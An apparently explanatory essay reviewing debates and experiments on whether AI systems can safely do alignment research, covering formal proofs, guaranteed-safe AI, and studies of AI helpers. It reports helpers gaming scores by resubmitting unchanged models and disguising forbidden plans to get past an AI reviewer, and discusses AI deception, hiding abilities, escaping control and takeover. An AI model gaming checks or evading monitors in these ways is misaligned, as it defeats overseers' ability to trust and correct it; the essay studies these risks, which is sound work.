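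Yudkowsky's remarks in 2013 give some support to this approach. He said that "reality bites back" against false beliefs, so an AI that thinks objects fall upwards will either learn better or stop working. But if somebody corrupts a tenth of an AI's utility function, the other nine-tenths may give the AI no reason to reverse the change. An AI with beliefs but no goals of its own would therefore avoid the kind of error that experience doesn't correct.

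He also warned that an AI good at predicting what people approve of will learn all the ways of fooling them. A Scientist AI would need to know these ways too, since manipulation is part of how the world works. Its safety depends on having no part that chooses answers for their effect on the reader, which is the limit Amodei suggested.

People would have to trust that training had produced such a system. Before using it as a guardrail, they would also have to define harm. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the design. Even if LawZero succeeds, someone else could put the system inside Tallinn's loop and turn it into an agent.

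A Scientist AI might be less useful for the central question in alignment, how a superintelligence would behave, than for other sciences. Researchers can correct predictions only by comparing them with what has happened, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. An honest predictor might often have to answer that it doesn't know. That would still be better than a confident guess, and it could help persuade developers to wait.

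### Proofs by an untrusted author

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that people needn't care what produces a proof, as long as it isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. Steinhardt called this an extreme case and thought people could also use other outputs of a black box, as long as they didn't simply accept them.

The proof assistant Lean shows how this works. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean's formal language. The author, human or AI, then supplies a proof in which every step follows one of a fixed set of rules, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. Finding a proof may take genius, but the kernel only has to confirm that the steps follow the rules, so it can be much simpler than the author. People have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer. A malicious author can look for a bug in the kernel, but if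 there isn't one, the kernel won't accept a proof of a false theorem.

Engineers have applied the same idea to software. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, a supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the customer's safety rules. The customer's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the customer doesn't have to trust the supplier.

AI systems now write such proofs in large numbers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from an unreleased model. The collection contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had set the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased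 Model*, so it claimed progress on about 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Readers can know that these formal theorems are true without asking whether the model was careful or honest, or what it was trying to achieve. People have to check the other results, more than 200 of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Proof checkers catch this kind of mistake. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland,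 a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable. He worried about the ones without Lean proofs, some of which he thought would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The formal theorem also has to mean what people think it means. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A mismatch is easy to miss. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions.

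Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with their statements, hypotheses, proofs and citations. Lean can find a gap in a proof, but it can't check whether the theorem proved is the one intended.

For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI kept people involved at this point. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model had produced the arguments, and that the company had helped put the proofs into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. People may have been less involved in choosing the October problems. Some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question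 about this.

Checking the formal statement before believing a result matters most when the result is surprising. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports a later OpenAI announcement that its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI had the result confirmed in Lean and promised to let other researchers examine it independently. If the formal statement is right, experts' earlier belief in the conjecture no longer matters.

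A correct proof may still leave people without the understanding they wanted. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Knowing the answer may be enough for a question about graphs, but alignment researchers may need the understanding more, because they will have to decide whether a theorem about one system has any bearing on the next.

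Mathematicians also start with definitions that they have agreed on for decades. There is no such definition of "does not deceive its users".

### Scaffolding

In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a *Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy*, which uses proofs to move safely from weak systems to powerful ones. Builders of a stone arch support the stones with a wooden frame until the arch can stand alone. Similarly, people would begin with AI systems under strict limits and prove that the systems stayed within them. They would then use those systems to help design less limited ones, with another proof at each stage.

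The early limits might cover which hardware a system runs on, how much computing power it uses and whether it can change its own code. Engineers can state these properties fairly exactly, and they don't depend on the AI's values, even if its goals are terrible.

This is bootstrapping with a stricter test at each handover than in Leike's plan, which relies on experiments and on researchers' judgement that the next model is trustworthy. Omohundro wanted a high level of confidence from formal proof. Löb's theorem makes it hard for one AI to vouch for the reasoning of a smarter one, but people can avoid relying on that if they check each proof with the same trusted program.

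The problem gets harder as people remove the limits. A system that may use only one computer can't do much harm or much research. The safety of a system that runs laboratories and writes its successor's training code depends on how it uses its freedom, and a proof that it stays within a memory limit doesn't establish that. People would need to define the property that the later proofs should establish, and for the final, powerful system, that definition may be close to the full theory of alignment. Weaker systems might help them find it, but no proof checker can check whether the definition is the right one.

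### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, Omohundro and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It asks for three things:

- A *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
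- A *verifier*, which provides a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

A water tank makes a simple example. The tank holds 100 litres, and an AI decides how much water to add each minute. In the world model, the level after a minute is

new level = old level + water added − water used,

and the water used is never negative. The specification says that the level must never exceed 100. Suppose an untrusted AI designs a complicated controller and also supplies a proof that it never adds more than 100 minus the current level. The new level is then at most 100, whatever happened before, so a tank that starts below the limit never overflows. Nobody has to understand the controller's other calculations or trust the AI that designed it.

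The verifier can't detect what the world model or the specification leaves out. If the tank in the example is outdoors, rain can make it overflow, and the proof is still valid because the world model has no rain in it. A controller that never adds water also passes, because the specification doesn't mention people going thirsty.

Andrew Dickson focused on the first problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, so people can at best get guarantees about an approximate model of the physical world. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, they lack both sufficiently detailed models and the measurements to put into them, and he doubted that AI would provide these soon. Someone who receives a proof about a machine also has to check that it applies to the machine in front of them. They can check a program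 by examining the file, but they have to keep inspecting a physical device.

Defenders of the approach reply that a model doesn't have to predict everything. It can use cautious limits, such as "between 0 and 5 litres of rain a minute", and the proof then covers every amount in that range. The framework also allows a guarantee that the probability of harm stays below some figure, which is less ambitious than certainty. To address the problem of inspection, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have proposed hardware that detects tampering.

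Cautious limits help, but they also restrict what a system can do. If 5 litres of rain can fall into a full tank while nobody uses any water, no controller that only adds water can be proved safe, so the engineers would have to install an overflow pipe. For a water tank, this is good engineering, and the method has the advantage of showing where a design can't be made safe. But for an AI that advises governments or runs biology experiments, the cautious assumptions might rule out almost every useful action.

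Dickson's objections are strongest against a guarantee for an AI acting freely in the world, and much weaker for environments that people have built and can describe exactly, such as software and computer chips. An AI that writes provably secure code for the computers that run other AI systems would help with safety, even if nobody had settled what humans value.

The British government's research agency ARIA backed the approach with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at its launch in 2024. Writing the proofs then looked like a major obstacle, because formal proofs had taken experts a lot of work. OpenAI's release suggests that this obstacle is shrinking quickly, but it provides no comparable evidence about world models or specifications, which now look like the harder parts.

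An untrusted AI could also draft those, for example by proposing a model of a disease or a definition of harm. People could test the model against data and try the definition on difficult cases, but with no kernel to accept or reject the draft, they would have to read it and judge whether it was right. An AI with bad goals could therefore do more damage with a subtly wrong definition than with false proofs, which a kernel would reject.

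## Whether people can check alignment research done by AI

Most alignment research doesn't come as formal proofs, so people have to read and judge it themselves, as they would a definition of "safe". Letting AI help before the theory is settled therefore depends on people recognising good alignment research that they did not produce and perhaps could not have. The two sides' first major disagreement is over whether people can do this.

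### Judging and producing

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky that judging research is far easier than producing it in virtually every area of research and development. People who could never design a better battery can measure how long one lasts, and a mathematician may need only a few days to follow a proof that took years to find. Funders and research managers rely on this, since much of their job is choosing between other people's ideas.

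Christiano also expected AI to help in small ways at first. An AI could suggest an idea, point out a problem with it or propose a change long before it could run a whole research programme, and researchers can often judge such small suggestions by trying them.

Yudkowsky had argued earlier that month that people can't tell by inspecting a powerful AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because the output takes effect in a world they only partly understand. He also argued that people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes, and that an AI trained on their ratings learns those mistakes.

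People would have to judge a method for aligning superintelligence before its most important test, because they might not get another try if it failed. By contrast, if a new battery fails, its owner finds out and buys another.

The history of alignment research gives Yudkowsky some support. He and Christiano have disagreed for more than a decade about which approaches could work, and informed people still side with each of them. Carlsmith notes that this is awkward for anyone who wants an AI as good as the best human experts, because somebody has to say who those experts are.

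But Carlsmith points out that anyone who hopes human researchers will solve alignment must already assume that those researchers can recognise a solution. Checking an AI's work is still different from checking a colleague's, because people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know about the colleague. They usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they have much less evidence that an AI is. They may therefore need to check an AI's work more thoroughly to be equally confident in it.

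Carlsmith's distinction between experimental and conceptual research explains much of the disagreement. Christiano's claim is more plausible for experiments than for conceptual work. A new account of what makes an AI's goals stable, for example, might persuade only half the field, with no experiment to settle the matter.

Empirical and conceptual research can be hard to separate. One reader of Carlsmith's essay described finding two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb its chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both figures. The reader's explanation was that one experiment didn't measure what the researchers thought it did, and somebody had to think of that before anyone could test it. Carlsmith replied that once somebody has proposed such an explanation, further experiments can usually check it.

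The reader then raised a harder problem. If a researcher asks an AI whether a paper is missing anything important and the AI names a gap, the researcher can check whether the gap is real, but an answer that the paper is fine leaves nothing specific to check. Carlsmith thought this was a general difficulty in getting good work out of AI, and no worse for alignment than for other sciences. That may be right, but an overlooked gap in a safety argument could do far more harm than one in most scientific papers.

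In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested how consistently people judge research by having two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Both figures are consistent with each committee accepting roughly a quarter of submissions. Out of 100 papers, each would accept 25, including about 12 that the other rejected, so they would disagree on about 24.

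Busy reviewers choosing between decent papers have a different task from a team that spends months on one safety question. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that experts can easily recognize good research.

### Ten faults with a score

Chen and colleagues' study of ten well-known faults provides the best experimental support for Christiano's side. They had benchmarks for each fault, so nobody had to read a proposed fix and guess whether it would work. The helpers ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on other developers' small open models, which had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

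| Fault | What the model does wrong | Model the helpers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by an adversarial prompt | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
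| Deception | Under pressure, states something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
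| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed earlier research. Five helpers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each helper chose a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and posted the score where the other helpers could see it, then started again with another idea. The system froze each paper before the result came in, so the helper couldn't change its explanation afterwards. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.

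The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% of the time afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap: (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each fault using a geometric mean. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, so a helper couldn't score well by defeating one type of jailbreak and ignoring the rest.

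Scores rose for all ten faults. The gains carried over to the held-back benchmarks and to larger models, and mostly held up in longer conversations in which another AI invented new scenarios to provoke the fault. When helpers had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

The results were real improvements rather than cures. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

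Chen and colleagues also compared the helpers with 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The helpers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The helpers had an advantage. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and revise it, while the helpers tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and learned from every score. The best of 150 scores is also partly luck. Suppose, for illustration, that all 150 methods are equally good and random error typically moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The top score would then be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat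 the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that helpers can supply promising methods for people to refine, in numbers that people can't match.

A second comparison was between 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas and 30 runs in which the helpers chose their own direction. More surprisingly, the human ideas made no difference to how well the helpers did.

People still made the most important judgments in advance. They chose the ten faults and decided which benchmarks measured them, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before including it. Software could then score hundreds of methods without anyone assessing the ideas behind them. Christiano's argument holds here, under the conditions that suit it best.

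The scoring also missed some side effects. A method failed the test for lost abilities only if the drop was too large to be chance, and the samples were so small that drops of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every one of those methods passed, so a developer who looked only at the pass mark would have concluded that the fixes barely reduced the models' abilities.

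Some helpers also tried to cheat. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the helper resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other helpers built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed proposals. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method. These results are reassuring, but they cover only the cheating that the monitor caught.

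### Two questions without a score

Most research questions have no numerical score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resembles the data it was trained on.

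Both main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which had done well on the ten faults. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The graders rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for things like passwords and a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

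Their first ideas were also reasonable, and the graders recognised some of their own early approaches among them. The agents went wrong after those ideas did badly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small, weak tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to find did not exist. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

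The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Over many rounds, their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its comments included many of the graders' main criticisms. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed serious objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

Kirgis and colleagues saw signs that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it. But they pointed out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about them. The AI reviewer was also too generous, usually giving "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

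The human graders recognised the bad work, but they had spent months on the same questions, and the faults were plain to them. A convincing paper with a hidden mistake would have been much harder to judge, and so would work on a question that no human had already worked on.

The experiment has other limits. It covered two papers, and the graders co-authored the study, knew they were reading an AI's work, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers, which could soon change the findings.

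Opus 4.8 did well when it could repeatedly test ideas against a trustworthy score and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the missing score may not explain the whole difference. But the agents' engineering was good in both settings, so their judgement is the most likely weakness.

### Mistakes without scheming

People could see that the two rejected papers had failed. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that fails without anyone noticing, which they argue could happen even if the AI helper isn't scheming.

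The argument is about tasks that are *hard to supervise*, meaning that people make systematic errors when judging the results. These are worse than random errors. A majority vote among ten reviewers will correct many unrelated mistakes, but if the reviewers share a blind spot, they will outvote anyone who sees the problem.

Alignment research has several tasks of this kind. Researchers have to judge how much they can learn about an AI's behaviour when the stakes are real from a safe measurement, such as how honestly it answers test questions. They also have to combine many such results into one estimate of the risk, and to decide which lines of research deserve more work.

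An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people approve of. Suppose its early research contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10. Training then removes the kinds of error that reviewers caught.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers catch | Errors reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
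| After training | 10 | 90 | 18 | 82 |

Errors reviewers can see have fallen by 82%, while errors they miss have fallen by only 18%. The research has improved, but much less than the reviewers think, so they would probably trust it more than they should.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why an AI's errors could be harder to find than a person's. AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI writing a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to read. Eventually, some of their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

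At present, people usually choose the measures used in alignment research, and AI systems try to improve results on them. Once AI systems also invent the measures, a flaw in one will affect every later experiment that relies on it.

The reasoning is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence yet of how large the problem is. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and reports that oversell unfinished work, but people found all of these errors, and nobody can cite the ones that went unnoticed. Researchers would learn more by planting errors and counting how many get through than by arguing about it.

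The argument also doesn't show that people should do the research without AI. Human researchers also have blind spots, and reviewers miss some of their mistakes. If AI helpers make twice as many hidden errors as people do but also find important problems that people would never find, the help could still be worth having, as long as people don't treat the results as more certain than they are.

### Five lines of evidence

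Like weak safeguards, several uncertain pieces of evidence help much less if they can all go wrong for the same reason.

Suppose a new model is in fact unsafe. A developer has five lines of evidence about it, perhaps from tests of its behaviour, studies of its internal workings and experiments on similar models. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly indicating that the model is safe. If they go wrong independently, the chance that all five do is

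0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 cases.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five share a flaw. For example, they might all assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test. If that assumption is false, all five give the wrong answer together. For each line still to be wrong 10% of the time overall, its chance of failing for some separate reason must be about 5.3%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The chance that all five are wrong is then

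0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or about once in 20 cases. That is 5,000 times the first figure, although each line of evidence is exactly as reliable as before. Someone who examined them one at a time would see no difference.

The possible shared flaw affects the developer's conclusion just as much. Suppose a safe model always passes, and the developer initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After five good results, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 1 in 100,000 if the evidence is independent. With the possible shared flaw, that chance is 0.05 / (1 + 0.05), or about 1 in 21.

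Five more lines of evidence with the same possible flaw would leave the chance that everything fails at about 1 in 20. Adding one line that doesn't share the flaw and is wrong 10% of the time would reduce that chance to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Even if that line were wrong 30% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1 in 67.

Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, using an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and one in ten if they always fail together. They then considered which of seven alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They found that three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker system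 supervise a stronger one.

Four of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai analyze could fail at once if Yudkowsky is right that judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their own reading of each technique rather than on experiments.

Research by AI helpers may be especially prone to shared flaws. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they may all overlook the same thing. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming, and that all depend on one theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the ten papers together provide little better evidence than one of them would alone.

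Links like this can also appear suddenly. For example, several safety results might assume that a model can't interfere with its own training. Even if these results are sound for today's model, they could all fail at once for the first model that learns to interfere.

The study of the ten faults shows how easily this overlap can arise. Claude models proposed the fixes, surveyed the literature, inspected the code and looked for cheating. Another Claude model ran the test conversations and scored them. Nothing suggests that this spoiled the results, and some benchmarks used fixed rules rather than an AI's judgment. But models from one family did several of the checks, so the checks probably provided less independent confirmation than the same number of unrelated checks would have.

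Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same problem throughout the economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheaper to produce, people's limited capacity to check that work will hold back progress, and that using AI to check AI will create false confidence because the systems share blind spots. They also worry that a company that gives all its routine work to AI may later have nobody able to supervise the AI, because people become experts partly by doing that work. This is a prediction from an economic model, but it plausibly applies to alignment, which already has few experts.

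### Better ways of checking

Bowkis and colleagues think AI helpers have to become reliable at the tasks people judge badly. They think training on human approval can't achieve this alone, because people may approve work that is wrong. They don't conclude that people should give up on AI helpers, and they see two leading approaches, both of which they think need more research.

The first approach is to train a helper on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a helper might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it becomes good at designing better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the helper will learn to predict a faulty measurement.

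It is also hard to know whether the right skill has carried over to problems that researchers can't mark. Suppose they can mark problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. A helper that has learned to find correct answers will do well on the first two levels, and so will one that has learned to find answers that researchers think are correct. Their answers will differ only at level 3, where nobody can mark the work.

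The second approach is *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. A large question might be broken into smaller ones, or two AI systems might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Proponents of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because the opposing system can show the judge the weakest step in the argument.

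Carlsmith doubts that breaking up the work always helps. A large team of untrained people probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, no matter how many small questions they split it into. But he points out that the first AI helpers only need to match the best human researchers. Checking work at that level should be much easier than checking work far beyond it.

Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement. For example, researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can study it, and they must then judge how much they can infer from the result about a model that wasn't trained to misbehave. The answers are also probabilities that depend on one another, and existing oversight methods have no good way to combine them. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes map such dependencies, which could help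 where people know what the dependencies are.

They suggest several ways to test whether oversight works. Non-experts could use AI assistance to judge research that experts can mark reliably, to show how much it improves their judgement. One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. Helpers could also attempt research that people have finished but that was not in the helpers' training data, much as the agents did with the two unpublished papers.

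Another suggestion is to have an AI replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture the same findings. A second AI would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. If it succeeded, people would have much less to read and fewer overlapping results to combine. However, a faithful condensed version would preserve any mistake repeated throughout the original research.

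Alignment researchers won't have to develop all the methods for checking AI's work alone. Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into this, because they want to sell AI that does biology or writes software, and bad work would cost them money. That is a good reason to expect progress on catching ordinary errors, but a weaker reason to expect it on errors that do no commercial harm until a much more powerful system exists.

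### Known faults and the theory behind them

Chen and colleagues also ran an early trial that comes closer to bootstrapping. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index of ability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set used only about 2,400 examples and raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

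It is impressive that a somewhat weaker model could do this so cheaply, but the unfinished model had already received some alignment-related training, and the score covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce. Anthropic's own training presumably had to deal with many other things. The trial shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one when people have already decided what to measure, but it does not show that the weaker model could identify anything they had overlooked.

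The hidden benchmarks were also deliberately limited to new situations in which each fault had the same underlying cause. A model that lies under pressure, for example, may do so for different reasons from a model that lies because somebody told it to, and a fix for one might not work on the other. The experiment tested only whether a fix for lying under pressure would work in new cases of lying under pressure. A theory of alignment would have to explain when a fix for one cause should also work for another, but the helpers could score well without explaining this.

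Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks, which models normally go through as developers make them more capable. Their method also relied on fast results. Some faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, and an AI helper could try far fewer fixes for these in the same time. If improvements in ability remain quick to measure, alignment work could fall behind even with good helpers.

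One proposal is to train a model on records of earlier generations of AI to predict which new faults will appear in the next. Researchers could score those predictions when the next models arrived, which would make part of a theoretical argument measurable. But a method that predicted faults well in models that can't escape human control might not do so for the first model that can, and people would have to decide whether to trust its prediction before they built that model.

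## Whether a system able to help can be trusted to help

An AI whose research people can check could still be a bad choice of helper, because it might do harm while it works or withhold its best ideas. The second major disagreement between the two sides is whether any AI can become capable of useful alignment research before it becomes capable of causing a catastrophe.

### The argument that a useful system is already dangerous

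Yudkowsky made the case against such an AI in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 43-point list of reasons for pessimism. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he was asking for no more than that, which is well short of proof of safety. He also thought people could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries, but he worried that they would have to succeed the first time they ran a system able to kill everyone.

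Yudkowsky expected that two years after one group became able to destroy the world with AI, five more would be able to do it. He argued that a careful developer couldn't stop them by building an AI too weak to hurt anyone. He concluded that an aligned AI has to do something large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one, which he called a *pivotal* use. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He didn't recommend this, but thought it would take only slightly more power than a pivotal use requires.

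He then argued that no AI able to do this is safe merely because it is weak. If the task needed only modest ability, people could already do it without AI. Since they can't, they would be relying on an AI to find plans they could not have found themselves, with consequences they could not fully predict. He also doubted that developers could give an AI only the helpful abilities, because a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

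In Yudkowsky's view, practice on weaker systems would help less than people hope, because some problems appear only in powerful ones. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has a real chance of succeeding. Another late problem is an AI changing its behaviour to look aligned. For lack of better information, Yudkowsky guessed that about half the problems of superintelligence would appear only after AI systems had started doing this.

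This is a strong argument about what it would take to end the danger, but alignment research is a smaller job. A helper that finds a better way to detect lying doesn't also have to stop every other developer. Yudkowsky could reply that the discovery is useless if a careless competitor ignores it. Somebody would have to deal with that competitor, but it could be a government, and MIRI's later call for a halt assumes that governments could do it.

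### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted much of this, including that people have to align the first really dangerous system without a failed attempt to learn from, and that an AI catastrophe might well look like an abrupt coup. He disagreed mainly about the order of events. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment work.

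Suppose that at today's pace there would be 24 months between the first useful helper and the first AI able to take over. If helpers double the speed of both AI development and alignment research, the gap shrinks to 12 months, but researchers still get 24 months' worth of alignment work done. If development goes three times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, the gap is eight months and they get 16 months' worth done. Christiano argued that rapid self-improvement would not necessarily leave alignment research behind. He admitted that this doesn't make the problem go away, since AI systems might fail at alignment just as people might.

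Christiano had several reasons for expecting the useful abilities to come first. Developers will train AI mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies work together, but an AI trying to manipulate people will often work alone. AI is also fast and cheap to run, so it could contribute a great deal even while it understood much of the world less well than people do. He originally added that such systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete. He withdrew this in the comments, though he still thought the AI contribution might be large.

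Christiano also disputed the idea that an AI would hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win. He argued that training favours impressive results, so it selects against systems that hold back. Before an AI can design molecular machines, we should therefore see earlier systems do something slightly less impressive. This argument is weaker when the quality of the work is hard to judge. If nobody can tell a brilliant paper about deception from an ordinary one, training can't penalise an AI for writing the ordinary one.

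Christiano thought researchers could prepare for problems that appear late by studying deception in advance. Once they had solved deception, he thought, they could study whatever problems it had been hiding. Yudkowsky had already considered deliberately producing dangerous behaviour early, but he doubted that anyone would foresee every kind, or that a fix made in the laboratory would still work in a superintelligence.

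Carlsmith also argues that somebody will probably have an AI capable of alignment research for at least a while before losing control of one. An AI that escaped human control would eventually have to solve alignment for itself, because it would want its successors to share its goals. This is plausible, but the period might be short, and an AI able to do the research might not be willing to do it for people.

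### How the two predictions have fared

If Yudkowsky was right, AI would likely become able to give really valuable research help at about the same time as it became able to take over, probably after a sharp jump in ability. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually, learning small tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in large projects that at first involved many people.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer lc, compares the two views with what happened and finds Christiano's much more accurate. Developers train AI roughly as he predicted in the GPT-3 era. They also use AI heavily in their own research, and no sharp jump has followed. In lc's experience of computer security, AI could do far more investigation overnight than a person could, but as of April 2026 lc would have understood basically everything it did if given an explanation.

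The essay also disputes the comparison with red and blue cars. Developers spend billions of dollars training models in particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than others. Developers could therefore train models specifically to detect reward hacking, or to check whether other models describe their own actions accurately.

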